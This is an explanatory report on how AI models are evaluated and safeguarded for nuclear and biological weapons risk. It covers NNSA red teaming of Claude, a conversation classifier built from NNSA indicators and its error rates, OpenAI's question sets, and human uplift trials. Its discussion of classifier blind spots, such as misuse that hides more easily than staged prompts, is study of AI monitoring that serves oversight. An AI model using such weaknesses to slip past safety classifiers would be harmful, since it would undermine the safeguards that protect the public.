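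The policy also doesn't create a general system for approving publications. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work. Two other provisions go further. Research institutions are to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, and agencies can attach conditions about handling information to their grants. An agency could use such a condition to keep some details of an unclassified study out of print. Officials had no means of doing something similar in 2012. It's unclear how such a condition would fit with Reagan's directive, which allows these restrictions only where a statute provides for them.

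### Graded access to biological data

Scientists have long argued about publishing dangerous papers because of what a person could learn from them, and they now also worry about what an AI model could learn from a large set of measurements, most of which no human would ever read. In February 2026 a group of researchers proposed in *Science* that governments should restrict a small part of new biological data according to its risk. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, gives a fuller account of the proposal and sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

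| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | For users who have proved their identity |
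| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | For approved uses |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural forms | For users who have passed screening |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in "trusted research environments". They would run their software on a secure computer that holds the data, and could take away only results that had passed a check. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, through a system called OpenSAFELY. This would address one of the problems that defeated the NSABB in 2012, because outside scientists could use sensitive details without receiving a copy.

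The case for restricting data depends on whether models need it. Bloomfield and colleagues cite ESM3 and Evo 2, two models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text, whose developers left out some data on viruses. Both then did worse on tasks involving viruses. When some of the same researchers later trained Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, its predictions about such viruses improved. This supports the idea that data matters, but it also means that leaving data out achieves little if anyone else can find it online and train the model on it.

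There is less evidence for the way the levels are arranged. The scheme puts its tightest controls on data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, on the assumption that a model cannot easily predict the behaviour from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will do. They say the scheme would need revising if larger models turn out to do this well, because the tightest controls would then be on the wrong data.

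They want Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. In their view, earlier dual-use policies made people apply vague standards and bound only scientists with government money. The board would publish precise definitions, and scientists would classify their data before collecting any and could appeal rulings. Privately funded laboratories would also have to comply. This would bring biology closer to nuclear law, because the status of data would depend on its subject, regardless of who paid for it. But the scheme is far narrower than nuclear law, and it keeps data available to qualified researchers with no government ties. It would also raise the question the *Progressive* case left open, whether the government can stop private citizens from publishing what they have found out for themselves.

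*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post otherwise favorable to the proposal, considers how it would have affected research at the start of the pandemic. Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks others were studying how the virus entered human cells, and vaccine makers chose their designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The proposal lets governments lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in January 2020 an expert panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. Lifting the restrictions automatically would be faster, but it would release data on a new human virus just when the data might be most dangerous. Neither the proposal nor the blog post fully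 resolves this problem.

A second worry is that the data are already public. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, agrees that trying to remove existing data from the internet would probably be futile and could damage public health. She supports controls anyway, because researchers have yet to produce most of the data that future models will need. She leaves open whether covering human pathogens will be enough or the controls will have to extend to other kinds of biology. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that the most competitive AI systems are built on enormous quantities of general data, so excluding large parts of biology could hold back useful models along with dangerous ones.

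Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who helped write the proposal, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should keep their access, but that nobody should post such data where people can download them anonymously. She does not claim to know when AI will make the worst outcomes possible, but she argues that experts have been bad at predicting what AI can do and that it is worth preparing for a catastrophe anyway. That is a reasonable argument for precautions that impose little burden, but it is less helpful for deciding how much delay to accept in vaccine research.

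University scientists may also have little reason to cooperate. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), another post from the University of Virginia, makes this point about a parallel Nuclear Threat Initiative plan to limit access to biological AI tools. Academic promotion committees took years to start rewarding people for releasing software openly, and few would give the same credit for a tool behind a controlled login. A laboratory that restricted access to its data would face the same problem and would also have to pay for the access controls. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared secure platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply. They suggest that NIH write the first version of the rules if Congress is slow, but those rules would again not cover scientists without NIH funding.

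## How a model is evaluated for nuclear risk

A developer can test whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon by giving the model to government staff with security clearances or by writing its own questions from public information. Anthropic has relied on cleared staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) since 2024. OpenAI wrote unclassified questions and published the scores, but warned that the questions could not cover the whole subject. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that build the most capable models, has since turned to whether a model could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear plant, which can be assessed with fewer weapon secrets.

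### Red teaming in a secure environment

NNSA staff began red-teaming a model called Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which revealed the work that November. (This may explain why Anthropic gives two start dates. The company could have agreed the partnership in February and handed over the model in April.)

An outside tester often sends questions to a developer's computers, where the company could read them. That would be a problem for NNSA because a specialist's questions can reveal what weapon designers consider important. Anthropic instead made Claude available in a top secret environment, where NNSA can keep both its questions and Claude's answers to itself. Anthropic believed that nobody had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment before. It prepared the model for government use through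 its partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business.

The staff then looked for ways people could misuse Claude to develop weapons. Anthropic has not published their findings. In its public accounts of the work, it also does not say how many people took part, how long they spent with each model, or what they counted as a dangerous answer. Nor does it say whether NNSA had a version of Claude without the usual safety training, as Anthropic's biological testers did.

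The pilot was due to run until February 2025 so that NNSA could also examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had announced that model in June 2024, five months before the Axios report, so it evidently released the model without waiting for the pilot to finish. Anthropic may have changed the timing for later models, but in its paragraph on nuclear risk for Opus 4.6 it doesn't mention a deadline or a result that would have stopped the release.

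After the red teaming, NNSA gives Anthropic "high-level metrics and guidance". NNSA might, for example, tell the company to be more careful with a certain subject without revealing which of Claude's answers were correct. Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In public, it has since described a filter for conversations, which does not require anyone to know how Claude performed.

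Anthropic and NNSA started the pilot voluntarily, about six months before President Biden issued an October 2024 memorandum that called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the partnership was also an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, where the government could use it for its own work.

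### Whether the environment could hold Restricted Data

NNSA (2026) announced on 30 June that it had set up a cloud environment with AWS for Secret/Restricted Data, and that no cloud had previously received "enterprise authorization" to process such data. Secret is a classification level and Restricted Data is a category of information, so approval to hold Top Secret material does not necessarily cover Restricted Data.

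The announcement makes it less clear what NNSA could have done with Claude in 2024. If no cloud was allowed to hold Restricted Data then, the red team could not have typed weapon secrets into a model running in one. But "enterprise" may mean only that this was the first approval for the whole agency, and NNSA could have given its red team a narrower approval for a single project. A spokesperson quoted in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* also called the new environment the first to receive *enterprise* authorization, which does not rule out earlier, smaller approvals. NNSA had already hired AWS for a $10 million pilot in what another spokesperson told FedScoop was a "secure, classified cloud environment". Neither spokesperson said whether any earlier cloud had held Restricted Data.

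The red team may also have kept secrets out of its questions by asking what an outsider would ask and judging the answers from its own knowledge. This would not have fully solved the legal problem, because an accurate answer from Claude might itself have counted as Restricted Data, which NNSA would have had to store lawfully. Or the evaluation may have run on separate government computers, since Axios mentions a top secret environment without describing the equipment. The public record does not show which of these happened.

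Whether the questions contain secrets would affect what the evaluation could find. Questions without secrets represent fairly well what a terrorist group or a curious amateur would ask, since neither has any. They represent less well what engineers in a state weapons programme would ask, because those engineers may already know a good deal and need help with one specific difficulty. The new environment could let NNSA study how a model would help such engineers. However, NNSA's announcement is about connecting its own laboratories and factories and about the Genesis Mission, a presidential programme to speed up science with AI, and does not mention evaluating commercial models.

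### How the indicator list became a filter

After a year of red teaming, Anthropic and NNSA began working on safeguards. NNSA drew up a list of indicators that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to have it, so the list is probably unclassified, with limits on who may see it. Anthropic has described the list's purpose but has not published the list.

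NNSA's list of subjects that concern it lets Anthropic recognise a worrying conversation without knowing which answers are correct. NNSA reveals something by sharing the list, but much less than it would by marking answers right or wrong.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams used the list to build the classifier, which labels conversations as they happen. To test it, Anthropic needed examples of worrying and harmless conversations. NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic took some example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

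Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If all these figures describe the same set, every error was a missed harmful prompt, because there were no false alarms. Errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) were harmful. A set of slightly more than 300 would then have contained about 80 harmless prompts, and the classifier would have missed about a dozen harmful ones.

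Eighty prompts are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. Under the statistical rule of three, an event that never happens in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. (A classifier that wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless prompts has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of making no mistakes on *n* of them, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.) For 80 prompts, that limit is a little under 4%, so the test is compatible with a classifier that wrongly flags about one in 27 harmless conversations.

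A false alarm rate that looks low in testing can still mean that most conversations flagged in real use are harmless, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. Suppose that 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and ten of them seek help with a weapon. A classifier with a 4% false alarm rate would flag about 4,000 harmless conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones. Even at 0.1%, it would flag about ten times as many harmless conversations as dangerous ones. These numbers are illustrative, since Anthropic hasn't published how many conversations the classifier flags.

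The rule of three also holds only if the test prompts resemble what people really write, and Anthropic found that they did not entirely. When it ran the classifier on part of Claude's ordinary traffic, the conversations were more varied than the artificial ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing them. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second tool, which has more context because it summarises several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's red team, who were sending Claude deliberately worrying prompts and did not know the classifier was running. That is encouraging, but people imitating misuse may be easier to catch than someone trying to hide it.

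Anthropic does not say whether the final figures come from new prompts or from ones it had already used to adjust the classifier. If it reused prompts, the figures probably overstate the classifier's performance somewhat.

None of these figures shows how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons. The same classifier could score just as well on a model that knew no physics, because a question about weapon design is worrying whether or not the model can answer it. Anthropic has offered its approach to other developers, partly through the Frontier Model Forum, and its spokesperson told FedScoop that those developers could easily adopt it. A company could therefore install the classifier without having its own model evaluated for nuclear ability.

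### Whether there is anything to filter

In the *WIRED* article *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Matthew Gault (2025) examined whether the classifier would work and included criticism from Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research organisation. According to the institute's summary of the article, Khlaaf considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier protects nothing.

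Her argument is stronger against the evaluation than against the classifier. If NNSA's staff questioned Claude for a year and never got a secret out of it, that might mean Claude is safe, or only that nobody had given it the relevant documents. The second explanation would be less reassuring, because a later model might learn from a leaked document or work out the missing steps itself. NNSA's staff could probably tell which explanation was right from Claude's mistakes, but outsiders can't see the answers.

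The argument also assumes that the danger lies in secrets. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and the government classified his work, according to Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?*. Nobody built the device, so his design is only weak evidence that it would have exploded. Like the Nth Country Experiment, though, it suggests that a model could speed up the work without revealing any secrets. Case Lackner and Kara (2025) think it possible that a group without state backing could make a crude nuclear device from published information, as they write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.

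This reply creates a problem for Anthropic. If published information is already enough for a crude device, then a lack of information is not what stops terrorists, and a model that supplies it more conveniently may not change much. Case Lackner, a former nuclear security officer at the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Kara, an AI safety researcher, take that view and note that specialists generally consider access to nuclear material the main obstacle.

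Anthropic can also defend the classifier without claiming that Claude is dangerous now. The classifier can find people who ask for help with a bomb, and the company would want to know about them even if the model's answers were useless. Safeguards also take time to build. In October 2024, a year before Gault's article, Anthropic wrote in a passage quoted by Princeton CITP that it had earlier warned of real CBRN risks within two to three years and now believed they were substantially closer. If that was right, it made sense to have the classifier running before a model could do harm, but this doesn't show that the classifier was needed in 2025. The phrase "security theater" is fair if Anthropic's customers take a good score for the classifier as proof that someone has measured the danger.

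### OpenAI's unclassified questions

OpenAI evaluated GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, for nuclear risk without using secret information. It used two sets of multiple-choice questions. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, with an emphasis on subjects relevant to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, including reactor physics, enrichment, and the theft of nuclear material. The other had 87 harder questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, connections between fields, or extra calculations. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT with a doctorate in nuclear engineering, wrote both sets.

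The questions in the harder set were unclassified but "potentially sensitive", and most were not about building a nuclear weapon. OpenAI says they covered nine topics but lists ten. Only two, enrichment and improvised nuclear devices, are directly about making a nuclear explosive. The others include the theft of radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, devices that scatter radioactive material, sabotage, and ways of evading detectors. This is roughly what one would expect from a test without classified information. Radioactive sources are used worldwide and much has been published about their security, while the Atomic Energy Act keeps detailed weapon design secret.

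Deep research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports, scored highest, with 77% on the general set and 74% on the harder one. GPT-4.5 did about as well as o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on the general questions, and scored 9% above the older GPT-4o on the harder ones. In OpenAI's earlier assessment of deep research, which used the same questions, all the models except GPT-4o got similar scores on the general set, and deep research with web access beat a model called o1 by only 3%. The models could not simply have found the answers online, because OpenAI had commissioned the questions and kept them private.

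It is hard to know how worrying a score of 74% is, partly because OpenAI's discussion of the nuclear questions contains no human scores. For its biology questions on tacit knowledge, OpenAI reported that experts working towards a consensus got 80%, and that a score of 63% placed a scientist with a doctorate at the 80th percentile. OpenAI also rated GPT-4.5 "Medium" for chemical and biological risk but did not rate it for nuclear risk. It named no score on the nuclear questions that would have led to a higher rating or new safeguards.

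OpenAI disclosed that it had not used classified information or Restricted Data, so it could not assess certain steps in making a weapon. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy's involvement. Based on the information it had, OpenAI believed that neither model could "meaningfully assist" in developing a nuclear or radiological weapon, but it added that this judgement was limited by what it could test.

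The scores alone can't support that conclusion. A model that correctly answers three quarters of an expert's difficult questions might be of some use to a beginner, and nobody tested this by giving beginners the model. OpenAI seems to have relied at least as much on physical obstacles. It pointed out that fissile material and the plants that produce it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide. That is a good argument about nuclear weapons, but it would apply however well a model answered the questions. It is also much weaker for radiological weapons, which need no fissile material.

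### Why OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, lists a few "Tracked Categories" of risk, which OpenAI measures for each major release and for which it sets capability thresholds. These include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Nuclear and radiological weapons are among the "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but doesn't commit to measuring for each major release.

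OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. OpenAI must be able to describe a plausible way for AI to lead to the harm, and to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be harm that people could not have caused, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021. And it must either happen at once or be impossible to stop once it has begun.

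Nuclear risk clearly meets the severity criterion, but the difficulty appears to be measuring it. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* says that building a working weapon takes considerable classified expertise, that fissile material and special equipment are hard to get, and that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". OpenAI says it will keep developing threat models (accounts of how someone might use AI to cause harm) and will talk to national security officials about how to assess the risk.

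Under this reasoning, a company can drop a danger of any size from the list of risks it measures because the information needed to measure it is classified. Physical obstacles are a better reason to give nuclear risk less attention, and OpenAI mentions those too, but it would not need to mention classification if they were the whole reason. A company that gave both reasons equal weight could ask the Department of Energy to measure nuclear risk, as Anthropic has done, and still keep it on its own list.

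OpenAI also defines the nuclear ability that would concern it narrowly. A model would have to help create a radiological threat, or enable or greatly accelerate work on a nuclear one, "while remaining undetected". The condition makes sense for terrorists, who would probably fail if the authorities noticed them. A government that has decided to build a weapon openly, or whose programme other countries already know about, might not need to hide. If a model had this ability, OpenAI says it would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. For biological weapons, the framework instead sets two thresholds in advance and lists what the company must do at each.

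OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it complies with new laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. The framework treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks as one risk and has three tiers for a model's ability to assist with them. The lowest tier covers models that offer little more help than a search engine. The middle tier covers models that can help beginners create known biological or chemical threats. The top tier covers models that could help create new threats comparable to the most dangerous biological agents, or that could engineer a biological threat without human help. Neither of the upper tiers describes anything a model could do with nuclear weapons.

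OpenAI's 2026 system cards emphasize risks other than nuclear weapons. The introduction to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, mentions targeted red teaming for cybersecurity and biology. The July card for GPT-5.6 describes safeguards based on threat models in the same two fields. The safety overview of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, is mostly about cyberattacks and whether the model stays within its instructions. It doesn't mention nuclear weapons or discuss biological ones, so it is a poor guide to what OpenAI evaluated. These summaries fit the 2025 decision to stop tracking nuclear risk, but OpenAI, or a government body on its behalf, may still have tested the models on nuclear questions.

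### From weapon design to guarded material

The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (30 January 2026) suggests a way to study nuclear risk without weapon secrets. In 2025, the Forum held workshops with the VCDNP for AI developers and people who protect nuclear sites. The nuclear specialists observed that outsiders could make little progress on weapon design without extensive expertise and highly classified information. The Forum concluded that it could avoid this difficulty by studying how someone would obtain nuclear material. Anyone without a state's resources must do this before building a device, and nearly all of the material is in guarded facilities.

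The participants repeatedly identified two outcomes as the most serious: theft of enough nuclear material, in a suitable form, to make a device, and sabotage that released a large amount of radiation from a nuclear plant. The question for AI developers was whether a model could make either more likely to succeed.

Case Lackner and Kara, whose report came out of the same workshops, divide such an attack into choosing a target, planning, and carrying out the plan. The specialists mostly expected AI to help with the first two. Regulators and courts have published a great deal about civilian nuclear sites in licence applications, environmental assessments and legal proceedings. Until now the quantity has been some protection, because few criminals could read it all and draw conclusions, but a model can read it quickly. To carry out an attack at the best-protected sites, someone would probably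 still have to get inside. The specialists therefore expected AI to speed up familiar kinds of attack more than to create new ones, and some pointed out that older software could already search large collections of documents.

The Forum's approach makes evaluators easier to find, because people who work in nuclear security can mark a test about theft or sabotage, and they far outnumber weapon designers. Developers can also reuse methods from security work on power grids and other infrastructure, where many of the same abilities matter, such as planning a break-in or deceiving an employee. The Forum plans to design evaluations that use no sensitive or classified information.

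But tests about site security face a secrecy problem too. The Forum acknowledges that much of the important information about how sites are protected is sensitive or classified, depending on the country and the facility. Without it, developers will find it hard to write realistic tests or decide which results should worry them. This secrecy may be easier to work around than secrecy about weapon physics. Weapon physics is the same everywhere, so an accurate question about it may give something away, whereas a security test could use an invented site with invented weaknesses. Evaluators would still need someone who knows real sites to judge, without describing one, whether the invented site was too easy.

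The Forum also suggests that testing and strengthening the defences of nuclear sites might be more useful than concentrating on what AI models can do. The argument for this is good, because if nuclear material is the bottleneck, stronger site security helps against every thief, including those who use no AI. But the suggestion also suits the Forum's members, who build the models and would have less to do if nuclear operators did more. Case Lackner and Kara likewise conclude that the burden will fall disproportionately on the people responsible for nuclear security. They describe their research as independent, although the Forum paid for the workshops behind their report.

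Their reasons hold up fairly well regardless of who paid. Some developers release models that anyone can download and run, and malicious users can easily remove the safeguards from these models. Other developers may never install safeguards. Nuclear sites also vary so much, and so much about them is secret, that no AI company could anticipate every way its model could be misused against them. Case Lackner and Kara still want developers to stop their models from reconstructing sensitive details such as the layout of a site. They also suggest that governments reconsider how much they publish about nuclear facilities. As with biological data, restricting information would have a drawback, since people who live near a nuclear plant have good reasons to want to know how safe it is.

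Their report mainly recommends regular, informal meetings where AI developers and nuclear security specialists can share sensitive information without being quoted. Very few people know both subjects well, and neither group can judge the risk alone. The meetings might lead to better tests, but the public might not learn what the participants discussed.

Studying theft and sabotage also leaves out the countries most capable of building nuclear weapons. A government with its own reactors or enrichment plants does not need to break into anyone else's, and its engineers would be more likely to ask a model about production or design. Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold concerned this kind of user, a state programme with moderate resources. The Forum's planned tests would reveal little about how much a model could help such a programme, so developers would still have to ask NNSA.

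## How a model is evaluated for biological risk

An AI developer can legally hire virologists to judge its model's answers, so it can run most of a biological evaluation itself. The developer first describes a threat. Contractors turn parts of that threat into tasks, the model or human volunteers attempt them, and graders mark the results. The developer then compares the marks with an alarm level, a score it has decided would be worrying.

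When evaluating Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic worried more about a determined group working through a long series of steps than about any single dangerous answer. Those steps demand knowledge and skill, and they often go wrong. Anthropic therefore looked for the steps where such a group would probably get stuck and tested whether the model could help people past them.

The contractors influenced more than the questions. Deloitte designed one of the trials with human participants and its marking scheme, and Faculty's specialists reviewed the model's work on the computing tasks and helped choose the alarm levels. But Anthropic chose the threat and made the final judgement, which gave it far more control than it has over NNSA's nuclear evaluations.

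Most of these tests are what Anthropic calls "rule-out" evaluations. A low score shows that the model lacks an ability it would need to be dangerous, while a high score means only that the test can't rule out the danger. "Rule-in" evaluations, which are meant to show that a model has reached a dangerous level, are harder and rarer. Even a high score on one of those isn't decisive, because the two executives who make the decision consider all the evidence together.

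### Tests that a computer can mark

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about things that go wrong in virology laboratories. According to OpenAI, which uses 322 of the questions, each one presents a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets a question right only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 on a question with four statements and one time in 1,024 on a question with ten.

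SecureBio gave the test to 36 expert virologists, who averaged 22.1%. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. The all-or-nothing marking may exaggerate the gap. If every question had six statements, an expert who judged 78% of them correctly would score about 22% (0.78⁶), and a model that judged 89% correctly would score about 50%. The model is still ahead, but a score about twice as high doesn't mean it is twice as good as an expert.

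On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), Anthropic's threshold for concern is the experts' average score, and OpenAI's is 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Recent models have passed both thresholds, so their VCT scores are no longer evidence of low risk. The test is also too imprecise to compare strong models well. When Anthropic updated the software that runs it in 2026, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

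The long virology tasks come closer to a real project. The model has search tools and biological software, and must design a workflow and write laboratory instructions for obtaining a pathogen. Anthropic considers a score below 50% reassuring and one above 80% alarming. Opus 4.6's best scores in five attempts were 79% on a task about influenza and 90% on one about a SARS coronavirus. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had scored 84.5% and 91.2%. Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as its strongest biology model up to that point, so the drop probably reflects noise in the test more than a loss of ability.

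Another SecureBio test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would work and also pass the checks that companies making DNA to order use to detect dangerous sequences. No Claude model in the February card could reliably do both. By September, Anthropic was planning to drop the test because it doubted that automatic marking could determine whether a design would work in a living cell.

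### The protocol trial and its moving alarm

Because most automated tests were too easy, Anthropic relied more on trials with people. In the creative biology trial, the twenty molecular biologists had up to 20 hours over three days to write their plans. Anthropic had registered in advance that it would be worried if the two groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly agree that any one plan was highly creative or likely to work. People using Opus 4.6 did no better, statistically, than people using Opus 4.5. Twenty participants are too few to detect a small improvement, and a doubled score on a written plan doesn't mean that anyone is twice as likely to carry it out.

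In Deloitte's more specific trial, people with doctoral-level expertise wrote step-by-step instructions for reconstructing a hard-to-make virus. Graders gave each set of instructions an overall score and counted its "critical failures", the most serious mistakes, out of a possible 18. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 compares three models.

| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
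|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |

Fewer failures indicate a more helpful model, so an average below a set threshold triggers the alarm. In earlier rounds the threshold was 4.5, a quarter of the possible failures. Anthropic lowered it to 1.8, a tenth of them, for Opus 4.6, so a model now has to help people avoid many more mistakes to trigger the alarm. The change did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, because its average of 6.6 is above both thresholds.

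Anthropic said that, after further analysis and expert advice, it thought the new level better represented the obstacles people meet when they try to turn a complex protocol into physical work. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the 18 possible failures are equally likely and independent. At the old average of 4.5 failures per protocol, each happens a quarter of the time, and only about one protocol in 180 would have none (0.75¹⁸). At the new average of 1.8, about one in seven would have none (0.9¹⁸). Real mistakes cluster, since some people are more careful than others, so more protocols would be flawless at the old level than this calculation suggests, but most would probably still fail.

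But the old level had a different purpose. Anthropic had called it "an important signal of increasing model capabilities", and a warning is most useful before people begin to succeed. An average is also a poor measure of how well the best participant did, and a group that wanted a weapon would need only one good protocol. Its members could check one another's work and correct mistakes after a failed attempt. A cautious developer could have kept 4.5 as a warning and added 1.8 as a second, more serious one.

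The choice of warning level mattered for the next model in the series, Claude Mythos Preview. Experts using it averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to hugobowne's summary of its card, which is low enough to trigger the old warning level but well above the new one. Nobody in the trial produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic might have made the same decision about the model under the old level. But it would have had to explain why it was going ahead after its own warning level had been triggered.

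The trials in the table also allowed different amounts of time, and the number of failures falls as the time rises, from 8.4 in two days to 6.6 in three and 5.6 in four. Differences in time alone could explain the whole pattern, including why Opus 4.6 appears to do worse than Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that the trial conditions may account for some of it. It is fairer to compare people with and without the model in the same trial, because both groups had the same number of days. Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 no longer includes a count of critical failures in its results from human participants.

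### Beginners in a real laboratory

All of these tests and trials took place on paper or on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI models help beginners with the physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day, five days a week, in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked.

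The participants worked on five tasks that together served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The next three, the core tasks, were to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The last was to measure RNA. Staff gave safety training but no technical help, and participants had to work out for themselves which materials to request. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

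Four people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but so few people succeeded that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut people's chances of success by about three quarters or more than doubled them.

The trial was large enough to detect the difference its designers expected, from about 19% success without AI to 40% with it. But the work was much harder than they expected. With so few successes, Hong and colleagues estimate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the sequence. Their main result is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

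The researchers later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. The best estimate was that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. Other results also suggest that it helped. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the others reached the step.

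The most reasonable reading is that models from mid-2025 gave beginners modest help, and that help much greater than 2.6-fold was unlikely under these conditions. This is not a worst case. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials and set the tasks separately, which made the work easier than a real project. But the participants were new to both biology and skilled use of AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released models that score higher on written tests. (The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build such models, was one of the funders and had a representative on the study's advisory board. Hong and colleagues say funders were consulted about the design but had no authority over it.)

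### Why good answers may not produce good experiments

Some of the models in the trial already did well on virology questions. One reason they didn't help more is that experts write those questions. A VCT question describes the problem in precise technical language and includes the details that matter. A beginner whose cells are dying may not notice, or may not know which details matter.

Beginners also struggle to recognise a bad answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have noticed the errors. Anthropic reports the best of five attempts, which is a sensible way to find the limit of a model's ability, but a beginner with five different answers would have to guess which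 was best.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to show than to describe. The VCT includes images, but 40% of the people with AI never uploaded one to a model. People who used the models heavily were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were useful, while the group without them became more convinced that they would have been.

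Knowledge can be a barrier as well as hands-on skill. Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Far fewer people in either group completed DNA assembly, which depends heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials. Better models might improve those choices fairly quickly. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge matters, but some thought people overstate it as a barrier.

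### What Anthropic and OpenAI concluded in 2026

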